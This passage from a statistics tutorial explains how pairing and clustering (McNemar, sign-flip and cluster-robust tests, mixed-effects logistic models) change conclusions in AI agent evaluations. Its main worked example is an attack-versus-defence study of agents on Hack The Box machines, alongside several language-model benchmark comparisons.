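So the correlation is positive, as their argument requires, but very small. Accounting for the pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 9.9 percentage points to 9.4. Balassone and colleagues reported a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 45.5 points for the advantage of patching. With pairing, the interval is 7.6 to 44.6 points.

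The exact p-value falls from 0.0193 with Fisher's test to 0.0169 with McNemar's, and the uncorrected chi-square p-value falls from 0.0111 to 0.0105. A 5% smaller standard error would normally lower the chi-square p-value further, to about 0.008. But both tests estimate the variance as if the true rates were equal, and McNemar's estimate grows more when the observed rates are far apart, which cancels most of the gain here. The main finding holds in a paired analysis, though "amplified" is a strong word for the change.

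The more serious problem is that they could not have known this from the totals. Fisher's p-value is the same however many teams achieved both, but McNemar's depends on that number:

| Teams that achieved both | Only access | Only patch | Correlation | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 25 | −0.68 | 0.073 |
| 3 | 10 | 22 | −0.39 | 0.0501 |
| 7 | 6 | 18 | −0.01 | 0.023 |
| 8 (actual) | 5 | 17 | 0.09 | 0.017 |
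| 10 | 3 | 15 | 0.28 | 0.0075 |
| 13 | 0 | 12 | 0.58 | 0.0005 |

With the same 13 and 25 successes, the exact paired test would not have been significant at the 5% level if three or fewer teams had managed both. The mid-p version is less strict, but it still gives p = 0.053 in the top row. A result that is significant under the independence assumption can therefore lose significance in a paired analysis.

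### Complete defence

Balassone and colleagues also compared initial access with complete defence. Here, the definition alone settles the sign of the correlation, because a defence can't be complete if the attacker got in. Pairing each attack with the defence of the machine it targeted gives this table:

| | Complete defence | No complete defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 0 | 13 | 13 |
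| No initial access | 7 | 26 | 33 |
| Total | 7 | 39 | 46 |

The correlation is −0.27, the lowest possible with 13 intrusions and 7 complete defences, so no other arrangement of these results could be less favourable to the independence assumption.

| Comparison with initial access | Correlation | Chi-square, unpaired | Chi-square, paired | Exact, unpaired | Exact, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
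| Patch | 0.09 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| Operational defence | 0.10 | 0.635 | 0.617 | 0.813 | 0.804 |
| Complete defence | −0.27 | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.206 | 0.263 |

For complete defence, both kinds of p-value rise when the test accounts for the pairing. Treating the outcomes as independent was therefore not conservative, because it made the evidence for a difference look stronger than it was.

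Each unpaired test in the table should be compared with its paired counterpart. McNemar's chi-square test gives a lower p-value (0.180) than Fisher's exact test (0.206) because it is a less conservative kind of test, not because it accounts for pairing.

None of the results is significant, so ignoring the pairing did not produce a false positive here, but it did make the interval too narrow. Balassone and colleagues reported that the advantage of attack over complete defence lies between −3.6 and 29.7 percentage points. Accounting for the pairing widens the range to −5.6 to 31.7. The published interval therefore understates how large a difference the data still allow.

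Suppose both outcomes in such a comparison had a true rate of 10 in 46, the average of the two observed rates. If they were independent, Fisher's test at the 5% level would wrongly reject the null hypothesis slightly less than 3% of the time, because of the gaps between its possible p-values. If they could never occur together, it would do so about 5% of the time, and the uncorrected chi-square test about 8%. Fisher's test would still roughly keep to its stated level, but the negative correlation would remove the whole safety margin that Balassone and colleagues were relying on.

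Pairing by team instead of by machine weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. The correlation becomes −0.13 and the exact p-value becomes 0.238, still above Fisher's 0.206. The change comes from one team that both broke into its opponent's machine and completely defended its own in the first of two matches on a machine named Opera. For operational defence, pairing by team changes the sign of the correlation, from 0.10 to −0.13, but both values are small enough to be chance.

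### Why attack and defence might go together or apart

*Dyadic Data Analysis* (Kenny, Kashy and Cook, 2006) distinguishes several reasons why two members of a pair resemble each other or differ, and two of these reasons fit these matches well. "Common fate" means that both members face the same conditions, and a "partner effect" means that what one member does changes the other's outcome.

Attack and defence success should correlate positively because both depend on how obvious the same machine's flaws are. A machine with an obvious flaw, such as a default password, is easy to break into and easy to fix. On a machine with obscure flaws, both agents may spend 15 minutes and find nothing. In 6 of the 23 matches, neither team broke in or patched anything, which suggests some machines were hard for both roles.

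That argument assumes that flaws that are easy to find are also easy to exploit, which is not always true. Balassone and colleagues sorted the machines by type of weakness. On those open to SQL injection (slipping database commands into an input field), the defenders detected a vulnerability in all 4 deployments, but the attackers never got in. On those with unsafe file uploads, the defenders detected a vulnerability in 7 of 8 deployments, and the attackers got into 1. The samples are tiny, and detecting a flaw is not the same as patching it, but the results suggest that attackers and defenders find somewhat different machines difficult.

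The partner effect works in the opposite direction. If the defender closes a hole before the attacker reaches it, the patch prevents the intrusion. An attacker who gets in first might also interfere with the defender's work. How much this effect shows in the results depends on how the study defines success. A patch counts even if it comes after the intrusion or fixes a different flaw, so an attack and a patch can both succeed on the same machine, as happened on 8 machines. An attack and a complete defence cannot both succeed on the same machine.

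Negative correlation can also arise without any contact between the two agents. The teaching slides on nonindependence mention division of labour, where more work by one member means less by the other. Balassone and colleagues report that people had to redirect agents during the matches. If the same person watched both of a team's agents, helping one would have left less time for the other. This is only a possibility, because they do not say how they divided this work.

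The correlation of 0.09 may therefore reflect two opposing influences that nearly cancel, or only negligible influence. The match results don't show which. Balassone and colleagues note that, in some failed attacks, it was unclear whether the defender had blocked the attacker or the attacker had failed on its own by missing the flaw, trying the wrong exploit or doing nothing.

### Two models on the same questions

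The usual case, two models answering the same questions, is simpler. The models do not interact, so neither can block the other, and only the shared difficulty of the questions links their results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that pairing reduces the variance whenever the two models' scores are positively correlated across questions. Miller expects such a correlation even between unrelated models, so he calls the reduction "free".

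If the two models' scores are equally variable, the proportion by which the variance falls is simply the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller works through this case and gets a reduction of one third, which doesn't follow from his own formula.)

Kotawala measured the gain from pairing on real results by comparing every pair of five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, for 40 comparisons in total. For each comparison, he calculated how many questions a paired and an unpaired test would need to detect a gap of the observed size. The unpaired test always required more questions, by a median factor of 2.15. The middle half of the factors lay between 1.60 and 2.75, and the full range was 1.33 to 5.39. The factors closely follow the textbook prediction of $1/(1-\rho)$, so a factor of 2.15 corresponds to a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.53.

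One of these comparisons shows how much the p-value can depend on pairing. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B scored 0.46 percentage points apart over 10,042 questions, and the correlation between their answers was 0.81. McNemar's test gives a borderline p-value, 0.049 in its chi-square version and 0.054 in its exact version. An unpaired test on the same answers would give roughly 0.4 (recalculated from the correlation), which looks like no evidence of a difference.

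Correlations can be even higher between stronger models. Kotawala also compared models with adjacent ranks in the top ten of a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions on 14 subjects, and found correlations from 0.45 to 0.99. Two models with a correlation of 0.99 give nearly identical answers, so they are probably closely related, such as two versions fine-tuned from the same base model.

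Pairing can make estimates much more precise without changing the conclusions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Pairing lowered the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 percentage points to 1.3, which would otherwise have taken around 50% more questions. With either method, 5 of the 15 model comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and the other gaps were too small to detect. In a single test of whether all six models were equally accurate, accounting for which answers belonged to the same question did lower the p-value, from 0.013 to 0.0005.

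The gain is likely to be smaller for agents whose results vary from run to run, because two agents share the difficulty of each task but not the luck of each run. In one of Miller's examples, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. Two models with identical probabilities on every question would then have a correlation of only one third between single attempts, because two thirds of the variance in each outcome comes from run-to-run luck. Averaging several runs per question reduces this variance and raises the correlation.

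### When the sign is unknown

Researchers planning a study of attack and defence usually can't tell beforehand whether the correlation will be positive, and they can't learn much about it from a small sample. With the 46 deployments in the Hack The Box study, a correlation of 0.09 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, even before allowing for any resemblance between the two teams in a match.

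Kenny (2015), in *Dyadic Analysis*, recommends as a rule of thumb presuming that outcomes are dependent when there are fewer than 35 pairs. A correlation of about 0.45 in the harmful direction raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 10%, and detecting a correlation of that size with 80% probability takes at least 35 pairs.

One could argue for always using a paired test, since it loses little power when the outcomes turn out to be independent. Textbooks often warn that a paired t test loses power because it has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent pieces of information for estimating the variance. Zimmerman (1997), in *A Note on Interpretation of the Paired-Samples t Test*, called this loss slight compared with the distortion from ignoring correlation. In his later simulations with independent scores, the paired test detected a small difference 26.0% of the time with 25 pairs, and the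 unpaired test 28.2%. With 100 pairs, the rates were 28.3% and 28.8%.

McNemar's test also does not require a guess about the sign of the correlation, because it uses the observed number of discordant pairs, which negative correlation increases and positive correlation reduces.

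## What if the pairs share machines, matches or tasks?

McNemar's test allows the two outcomes within a pair to depend on each other, but it assumes that the pairs are independent. It treats each discordant pair as a separate toss of a fair coin. If one pair's result makes another pair's result more likely, some pairs partly repeat the information in others, and the test overstates the evidence.

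Pairs that share something often form a cluster, a group of observations whose outcomes tend to resemble each other. In agent benchmarks, several tasks may come from the same software project, several questions may refer to the same text, and researchers often run each task more than once.

The 46 pairs in the Hack The Box study come from 23 matches, so two pairs share each match and its machine. Some machines also came up in more than one match. Balassone and colleagues write that they used 20 machine configurations and repeated 3, but their table of results contains only 19 names, 4 of which appear twice (Juggler, Circus, Opera and Illogical). Both versions add up to 23 matches. One of the names might cover two different configurations, but that is a guess, and the calculations below assume 19 machines. (All figures for this study in this section are recalculations from the match results,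 except where the text says that Balassone and colleagues reported them.)

### How alike the two teams are

If the two teams' results in a match were independent, we would expect both teams to gain initial access in about 2 of the 23 matches, but both did in 4. Both teams patched something in 9 matches, compared with about 7 expected. The correlation between the two teams' results is 0.46 for initial access and 0.39 for patching, probably because some machines are easier than others to break into or to fix.

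A comparison of attack with defence depends on a slightly different correlation, which uses the difference between each team's two outcomes. Suppose each team scores +1 if it only patched, −1 if it only got in, and 0 if it did both or neither. The average score is 12/46, which is the 26-point gap between the two rates. If a machine were equally easy for both roles, teams would tend to do both and score 0, so the shared easiness would cancel out. But the two teams' scores have a correlation of 0.36, which suggests that machines differ in how much easier one role is than the other.

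### Cluster-robust standard errors

A cluster-robust standard error allows observations in the same cluster to be correlated. Miller brought the method into language-model evaluation in 2024, with a formula that Mandujano Reyes reproduces. In simpler notation, it is:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{(i,j)} d_i\,d_j$$

Here $SE$ is the ordinary standard error, $n$ is the number of observations, and $d_i$ is the score of observation $i$ minus the average score. The sum includes each combination of two observations $i$ and $j$ in the same cluster once. If both scores are above average or both are below it, the product $d_i d_j$ is positive and increases the standard error. If one is above average and the other below, the product is negative and reduces the standard error, so ignoring clusters can also make an estimate look less precise than it is.

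When all clusters have the same size $m$, the variance is multiplied by roughly

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\times\text{ICC}$$

where ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. With two teams per match and a correlation of 0.36, the design effect is 1.36. The 46 pairs therefore contain about as much information as 34 independent ones. The standard error of the gap rises from 9.4 percentage points to 11.0, and a standard correction for the small number of clusters brings it to 11.3.

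One can also cluster by machine, which puts all four teams that played on Circus, for example, in the same cluster. The standard error is then 13.3 points.

| What the analysis treats as independent | Number | Standard error (points) | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome | 92 | 9.9 | 0.019 (Fisher) |
| Every pair | 46 | 9.4 | 0.017 (McNemar) |
| Every match | 23 | 11.3 | 0.049 (sign-flip) |
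| Every machine | 19 | 13.3 | 0.135 (sign-flip) |

Ignoring the link between attack and defence within a pair made the test slightly conservative in this comparison, but ignoring the links between pairs makes it anti-conservative. A test that uses a standard error of 9.4 rejects a true null hypothesis about 10% of the time, instead of 5%, if the correct standard error is 11.3, and about 16% of the time if it is 13.3.

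### The sign-flip test

Cluster-robust standard errors are reliable only with a fairly large number of clusters, and 19 or 23 is not many. The cluster sign-flip test avoids this problem by counting possibilities, as Fisher's and McNemar's exact tests do.

The test first adds up the scores in each cluster. In the match on a machine named Uriel, both teams patched and neither got in, so the total is +2. In the match on Grapple, neither team patched and one got in, so the total is −1.

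| Patches minus intrusions | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of matches | 6 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

The grand total is 12. Under the null hypothesis, each match total was just as likely to have the opposite sign, so Uriel's +2 could have been −2. The two teams' scores flip together, which preserves any resemblance between them. The 9 totals of zero don't change when flipped, and the other 14 have $2^{14}$ = 16,384 possible combinations of signs.

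The last step is to count how many of these ways give a grand total at least as far from zero as 12. If all 14 totals are positive, the grand total is 20. Making a 2 negative lowers this by 4 and making a 1 negative lowers it by 2, so the grand total is 12 or more only if the sizes of the negative totals add up to 4 or less. There are 163 ways to do this with none of the 2s negative, 222 with one and 15 with two, or 400 in all. By symmetry, another 400 give −12 or less. The p-value is 800/16,384, or 0.049, so the result is only just significant at the 5% level.

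If every pair is its own cluster, this procedure is the same as the exact McNemar test. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives McNemar's test in a similar way.

With clustering by match, the sign-flip test also gives the same p-value whether a red agent is paired with its own team's blue agent or with the one it attacked, because both pairings give the same total for each match.

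The test requires slightly more than equal success rates, because it assumes that positive and negative match totals of the same size are equally likely. Equal rates guarantee this when a match has only one pair. With more pairs, the total could be +2 in a third of matches and −1 in the rest, which averages zero but is not symmetric. Symmetry is a reasonable assumption when comparing two equally good models on the same tasks, but when comparing attack with defence, the totals may not be symmetric even if the success rates are equal.

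### Match or machine?

When the analysis clusters by machine, the headline result is no longer significant. The machine totals are +4 for Circus and for Illogical, +3 for Opera, +2 for Uriel, and +1 or −1 for seven other machines. Of the 2,048 ways to assign signs to these 11 totals, 276 give a grand total of 12 or more in either direction, so the p-value is 0.135. If one of the four repeated names covers two machines, as the reported count of 20 might suggest, the p-value is between 0.097 and 0.135, depending on which name.

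The reason for the change is that the whole gap comes from the four machines that appeared twice:

| Machines | Teams | Intrusions | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 that appeared once | 30 | 11 | 11 |
| 4 that appeared twice | 16 | 2 | 14 |

On Circus, Illogical and Opera, all 12 teams patched something and only one gained access. Balassone and colleagues say the platform drew the machines at random, so these three presumably came up twice by chance. If every machine had equal weight regardless of how many matches it hosted, the gap between patching and access would be 16 points instead of 26.

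Clustering by match assumes that matches on the same machine are independent. This is reasonable if the conclusion is only about these machines, and even cautious, because it still counts differences between machines as chance variation. Clustering by machine assumes only that different machines are independent, and it suits a conclusion about the wider pool from which the platform drew them. Balassone and colleagues wanted to know whether AI agents are better at attacking or defending in general, so clustering by machine seems closer to their question.

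It also leaves only 19 clusters, and three of them dominate the result, so the test has little power and a p-value of 0.135 is not evidence that the two rates are equal. Either choice is defensible, but the two lead to different verdicts here, so researchers should choose the cluster before they see the data. No choice of cluster would extend the conclusion to other models, because all 46 teams used the same model.

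The cluster-robust standard error makes the evidence look stronger than the sign-flip test does. The gap of 26.1 points is 1.96 times the standard error of 13.3, right at the usual threshold for significance, but that threshold assumes many clusters. The t distribution, which accounts for there being only 19, gives a p-value of about 0.065 and a 95% confidence interval of −1.8 to 54.0 points. (Clustering by match gives an interval of 2.7 to 49.5.) The sign-flip test still gives weaker evidence, mainly because it calculates chance variation as if the true gap were zero, so the large totals on the repeated machines all count as chance variation.

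The difference between access and complete defence was already not significant, and accounting for clustering also weakens the evidence for it. The exact p-value rises from 0.26 to 0.37 when pairs are clustered by match and to 0.38 when they are clustered by machine.

### Clustered versions of McNemar's test

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compares patients' answers about their own history with a relative's answers to the same questions. Each patient and relative answered many questions, so their pairs of answers form a cluster, and an ordinary McNemar test could understate the standard error. The study therefore used a clustered version that Valerie Durkalski and colleagues published in 2003:

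$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_k (b_k-c_k)/n_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \left((b_k-c_k)/n_k\right)^2}$$

Cluster $k$ contains $n_k$ pairs, with $b_k$ discordant pairs in one direction and $c_k$ in the other. Dividing by $n_k$ gives every cluster the same weight. If every cluster contains one pair, the test statistic is McNemar's original formula.

Nancy Obuchowski proposed another version in 1998, which gives every pair the same weight, so larger clusters count for more. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) uses it to compare screening with AI as the second reader to screening with two human readers. Among the cases that went to arbitration, the study treated those read by the same two people as a cluster.

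The Hack The Box results give these p-values:

| Test | By match | By machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-flip, exact | 0.049 | 0.135 |
| Sign-flip, mid-p | 0.033 | 0.103 |
| Obuchowski | 0.038 | 0.105 |
| Durkalski | 0.034 | 0.185 |

The difference is significant in all four tests when pairs are clustered by match and in none when they are clustered by machine, so the choice of cluster matters more here than the choice of test. With clustering by machine, Durkalski's version of McNemar's test gives the highest p-value because it removes the extra weight of the machines that appeared twice. With clustering by match, every cluster contains two pairs, so the two clustered versions of McNemar's test differ only by a small-sample correction. A mixed-effects model accounts for clustering by giving each match or machine its own random effect.

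### Clusters of questions

Benchmarks that ask several questions about one text, or translate one question into several languages, contain clusters by design. According to Mandujano Reyes, Miller found that clustered standard errors could be up to three times the ordinary ones on DROP and RACE-H, which test reading comprehension, and MGSM, a set of translated maths problems. A threefold increase in the standard error means the benchmark is only as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

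Mandujano Reyes also simulated 250 clusters of questions with three strengths of clustering. Each cluster had 8 to 16 questions, or up to 24 in the strongest setting. The clustered standard error averaged 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the ordinary one.

Both sets of figures describe the uncertainty in one model's score. Clustering can matter much less when comparing two models. If a text is hard, both models do badly on its questions, and the difference between them may hardly change. Clustering affects the comparison only if that difference varies from text to text.

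Kotawala measured this for the top ten models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard, using the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters. For each of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the ranking, he checked whether the benchmark had enough questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. It had too few for 4 of the 9 pairs when he treated the questions as independent, and for 6 when he clustered them by subject.

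The median correlation within subjects was only 0.001. But subjects have 859 questions on average, and in clusters that large, even a correlation of 0.001 nearly doubles the variance (a design effect of about 1.9).

In the most striking case, the models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 percentage points apart, a gap that 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect. But the difference between them varied a lot by subject, which gave a correlation of 0.036 and a design effect of 31.5. This raised the required number of questions to 13,621, more than the 12,032 in the benchmark.

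Kotawala tried other clusters as a check. Randomly chosen clusters left the count of unresolved pairs at 4, as expected. Splitting each subject in half raised it to 5, and grouping questions into four difficulty levels raised it to 9. The last result deserves less weight, because it uses only four clusters and the difficulty levels come from the same models' answers.

Whether subjects should count as clusters is also debatable. Differences between subjects add uncertainty to a claim about which model would do better on new subjects. If the claim is only about these 14 subjects, they are a fixed part of the benchmark, and the original count of 4 is more appropriate. The choice between clustering by match and clustering by machine is the same.

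### Repeated runs of the same task

Agents often get different results when they repeat a task, so researchers run each task several times. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing evaluations, notes that one model's score can change between two evaluations by more than the reported gap between two models. Repeated runs reduce this noise, but they don't add new tasks to the sample.

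Suppose two agents differ on six tasks, with only the first succeeding on five and only the second succeeding on one. The exact McNemar p-value is 0.22. Now suppose each agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, and a researcher runs every task three times and pools the results. The split becomes 15 to 3 and the p-value falls to 0.008, although the extra runs add no new information.

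Most agents are less predictable than this, so extra runs usually do help. With $T$ tasks and $R$ runs of each task by each agent, the variance of the difference in success rates is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{R}\right)$$

where $\tau^2$ measures how much the true difference between the agents varies from task to task and $\sigma^2$ measures the run-to-run noise. More runs reduce only the second part. More tasks reduce both. If the question is about one particular task, as with the AI Security Institute's cyber range, $\tau^2$ doesn't matter and the runs can count as the independent observations.

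*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tested how well coding agents remember earlier work sessions. Each of its 60 tasks was designed to depend on information from an earlier session. Singh ran every task three times with each memory system. Agents passed 97 of 180 runs with a version of the commercial product Mem0 that stored past events word for word, and 82 of 180 with a simple log of past events.

Singh treated the task as the independent unit and used a sign-flip test that flips all three runs of a task together. The p-value was 0.027. Singh also reported the p-value after replacing the three runs with a majority vote, which was 0.219, and for each set of runs separately (0.219, 0.031 and 0.125). These p-values are enough to reconstruct how the two systems differed on each task:

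| Extra passes for Mem0, out of 3 runs | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 3 | 2 | 4 | 50 | 1 |

Pooling all 180 pairs of runs would give 17 discordant pairs in favour of Mem0 and 2 against, with an exact McNemar p-value of 0.0007. That p-value is far too small, because the 19 discordant pairs come from only ten tasks. The sign-flip test instead treats each task's total as a single unit. Of the 1,024 ways to assign signs to the ten totals, 28 give a result at least as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is 28/1,024, or the reported 0.027.

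The majority vote makes McNemar's test valid again because each task now contributes one pair, but it discards information. The four tasks on which Mem0 passed one extra run become ties, and a lead of three runs counts the same as a lead of two. Mem0 then wins five tasks and loses one. The vote also records only whether a system usually succeeds, not how often, so a system that passes every run looks identical to one that passes two out of three.

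Singh did not claim that Mem0 was better, partly because the result did not hold under the majority vote. This seems a weak reason, because the vote has less power and could easily miss a real difference. A better reason for caution is that Singh had not registered this comparison in advance as one of the main tests.

In *ResidualAuth*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) chose their statistical test based on how they produced the data. Their benchmark measures whether agents can tell who is still allowed to do what after someone's permission is withdrawn. Each item has two similar scenarios with opposite correct answers, and the agent has to get both right.

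They compared conditions with the exact McNemar test when the items were independent, and with Fisher's exact test when they generated separate items for each condition. When they tested versions of the same item repeatedly, they used a cluster sign-flip test, flipping all results for an item together.

One experiment used 16 items, each presented at four lengths of history, which gave 64 results for each condition. The model failed every item when it had only a short summary of past events and solved every item when it could look up the correct decision. Because all 16 items differed in the same direction, the sign-flip test gives a p-value of 2/65,536, or about 0.00003. Treating the 64 results as independent would give about $10^{-19}$ (both p-values recalculated from the counts).

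## How does a mixed-effects model handle paired outcomes?

A mixed-effects model describes the chance of success in every run with a single equation. Its fixed effects represent what researchers want to compare, such as attack and defence. Its random effects represent the tasks, machines or matches that happened to be in the sample, and allow outcomes from the same machine or match to resemble each other. This makes the model much more flexible than McNemar's test, but researchers have to assume how these effects combine.

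(All figures for the Hack The Box study in this section are recalculations from the match results, except where the text says that Balassone and colleagues reported them.)

### The model for the Hack The Box matches

The study has 92 yes/no outcomes from 46 pairs, 23 matches and 19 machines. A logistic model works with odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A 75% chance of success means odds of 3. The logarithm of the odds can be any number, so the model can add up as many influences as it likes without predicting a probability below 0 or above 100%. If $p$ is the probability of success, the model is

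$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + u_{\text{machine}} + s_{\text{machine}}\,x + v_{\text{match}} + w_{\text{pair}}$$

where $x$ is −½ for initial access and +½ for patching.

| Term | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | Average log odds of success over both roles | 1 |
| $\beta_1$ | Advantage of patching over access on an average machine | 1 |
| $u$ | How easy a machine is for both roles | 19 |
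| $s$ | How much a machine favours patching, compared with the average machine | 19 |
| $v$ | Anything else that helps or hinders both teams in a match | 23 |
| $w$ | Anything that helps or hinders both agents of one team | 46 |

The first two terms are fixed effects and the rest are random effects. The $u$, $v$ and $w$ terms are random intercepts because they raise or lower the odds for both roles equally. The $s$ term is a random slope because it changes the difference between the roles.

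The model treats the 19 values of $u$ as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and estimates only their spread. It does the same for $s$, $v$ and $w$. If $u$ has a standard deviation of 1, a machine one standard deviation easier than average has 2.7 times the usual odds of success in both roles. If $s$ has a standard deviation of 1, the odds ratio between patching and access is 2.7 times the usual one on a machine whose $s$ is one standard deviation above average. If $s$ had a variance of zero, patching would have the same advantage on every machine.

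In R, with the lme4 package, the model is

```
glmer(success ~ role + (1 + role || machine) + (1 | match) + (1 | pair),
      family = binomial)
```

Each bracket is a set of random effects, with the grouping variable after the bar. The double bar keeps $u$ and $s$ uncorrelated. A single bar would add their correlation as a seventh parameter to estimate from only 19 machines.

The model has no random slope for each pair, because a pair has only one attack and one patch. *Analysis of 1:1 Matched Cohort Studies and Twin Studies* (Sjölander, Johansson and colleagues, 2012), a review of methods for comparing twins and matched patients, notes that a model with an intercept for each pair already uses all the information in the paired table. Machines and matches can have their own slopes because each has at least two pairs.

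### How the model relates to McNemar's test

Suppose for now that patching has the same advantage on every machine, so there are no random slopes. Everything else that the two agents of a team share, from the machine to the match, then affects both outcomes equally. If the odds of access for a particular team are $o$, the odds of patching are $\psi o$, where $\psi = e^{\beta_1}$ is the odds ratio. The probabilities of the two kinds of discordant pair are

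$$P(\text{only patch}) = \frac{\psi o}{(1+o)(1+\psi o)}, \qquad P(\text{only access}) = \frac{o}{(1+o)(1+\psi o)}$$

The first is $\psi$ times the second, whatever $o$ is. So if we look only at discordant pairs, the machine's difficulty and everything else the pair shares cancels. This is the idea behind conditional logistic regression. *Improved Conditional Logistic Regression using Information in Concordant Pairs with Software* (Tennenbaum and Kapelner, 2026) traces it to Lionel Penrose, who used it in 1934 to study how parents' ages affect the risk of Down syndrome. Economists and epidemiologists reinvented it in the 1970s.

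For a simple paired table, the conditional estimate of the odds ratio is the number of discordant pairs in one direction divided by the number in the other. In the Hack The Box study this is 17/5, or 3.4. Using the formula from Sjölander and colleagues, the standard error of its logarithm is $\sqrt{1/17 + 1/5}$, or 0.51, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.25 to 9.2.

If the odds ratio is 1, the two kinds of discordant pair are equally likely, which is the null hypothesis of McNemar's test. The chi-square version of that test is a standard test of this model, known as the score test. Unlike McNemar's test, conditional logistic regression can include several variables at once, as *Asymptotic equivalence of paired Hotelling test and conditional logistic regression* (2016) points out.

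The mixed-effects model instead averages over all the values the pair effects might have. Sjölander and colleagues cite a 1994 result that, under mild conditions, a model with a random intercept for each pair gives the same odds ratio as the conditional method. For access and patching, such a model fits the paired table perfectly, with an odds ratio of 3.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.7 for the pair effects.

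If the model instead treats the pair effects as fixed, giving every pair its own dummy variable (1 for that pair and 0 for all others), the estimated odds ratio is the square of the correct one. Here that would be 3.4², or 11.6. Norman Breslow and Nicholas Day show this in their 1980 textbook for IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency.

This happens because ordinary logistic regression fits each pair's dummy coefficient so that the predicted successes in the pair add up to the observed number. A discordant pair has one success, so if the model predicts a chance $\mu$ for patching, it must predict $1-\mu$ for access. The predictions match the data when $\mu$ is 17/22. The predicted odds are then 17/5 for patching and 5/17 for access, so their ratio is (17/5)². The p-value is also far too small, at 0.0007 instead of the 0.016 that the conditional method gives with the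 same kind of test.

Adding more pairs doesn't help, because each one needs its own dummy. *Analysis of matched case-control studies* notes that with 100 pairs, the model needs 99 dummies for only 200 people. *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018) describes the imprecision of the dummies as "leaking" into the estimate of interest. Dummies are less of a problem when there are a few large groups, such as five tasks with 200 runs each.

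### Why the two odds ratios differ

The unpaired table gives an odds ratio of (25 × 33)/(21 × 13), or 3.02, which is smaller than 3.4. Balassone and colleagues reported it the other way round, as 0.33 for access compared with patching. Neither figure is a mistake. The odds ratio is a peculiar measure whose average over many tasks differs from its value on each task, as this invented example shows:

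| | First agent | Second agent | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 3.0 |
| Easy tasks | 75% | 90% | 15 points | 3.0 |
| Equal mix of both | 42.5% | 57.5% | 15 points | 1.8 |

The second agent has three times the odds of success on every task but only 1.8 times the odds overall. Statisticians call this property of the odds ratio non-collapsibility, and neither bias nor sample size causes it. The difference in percentage points doesn't have this property. When the odds ratio is the same for every pair, the population-wide odds ratio is never further from 1 than the within-pair odds ratio, and the gap between them grows as tasks vary more in difficulty. The two are close in this study because the pair effects are modest.

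Switching from access to patching while keeping the team, match and machine the same multiplies the odds of success by 3.4, the within-pair odds ratio. The population-wide odds ratio of 3.02 compares the odds for the two roles over all deployments. A developer who wants to know how an agent will do over a whole set of tasks needs the population-wide ratio, or better still the two success rates. Odds ratios are also easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Patching succeeded only 1.9 times as often as access, even though the population-wide odds ratio is about 3.

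The within-pair figure also relies on stronger assumptions. One is that the odds ratio is the same for every pair. If it isn't, Sjölander and colleagues show that the conditional method estimates a weighted average that has no simple interpretation. There is some reason to doubt the assumption here. On Circus, Illogical and Opera, 11 teams only patched and none only got in. On the other 16 machines the split was 6 to 5, an odds ratio of just 1.2. (Picking out the three machines after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast.)

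The other assumption is that the two outcomes are independent once we account for what the pair shares. This fails in twin studies if one twin's illness affects the other's, and in an attack/defence match if a patch blocks an intrusion. The estimated odds ratio is then generally wrong however large the sample, although it still tends towards 1 if the true odds ratio is 1 for every pair. So interference between attacker and defender is more of a problem for estimating the size of the difference than for testing whether there is one.

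### Random slopes

If the advantage of patching varies between machines, leaving out the random slope makes the model's uncertainty estimates too small. A linear version of the model, which uses the probability instead of the log odds, shows by how much. Its results are in percentage points, and for these data most of the calculation can be done by hand. The linear model is an approximation for yes/no outcomes, and Mandujano Reyes recommends checking such models against a logistic model or a rank-based test.

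All three versions below have random intercepts for machine, match and pair. They differ only in the random slope.

| Random slope for role | Patch minus access (points) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 8.8 | 0.004 |
| By match | 26 | 11.3 | 0.030 |
| By machine | 19 | 12.2 | 0.14 |

Without a random slope, the standard error is even smaller than the 9.4 points we get by treating all 46 pairs as independent. Random intercepts can only make a machine easier or harder for everyone. Two teams on the same machine tend to get the same result in the same role, so the model assumes that access and patching are just as strongly correlated. Their actual correlation is only 0.09, and the model therefore greatly overestimates how much noise the pairing cancels.

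With a slope by match, the linear model is equivalent to a t test on the 23 match totals, and its standard error equals the cluster-robust one for matches. A slope by machine also changes the estimate, from 26 points to 19. If machines differ in how much they favour patching, a second match on Circus adds less information about the average machine than a match on a new machine. The model therefore gives less weight to each match on a repeated machine, which lowers the estimate because patching did best on those machines.

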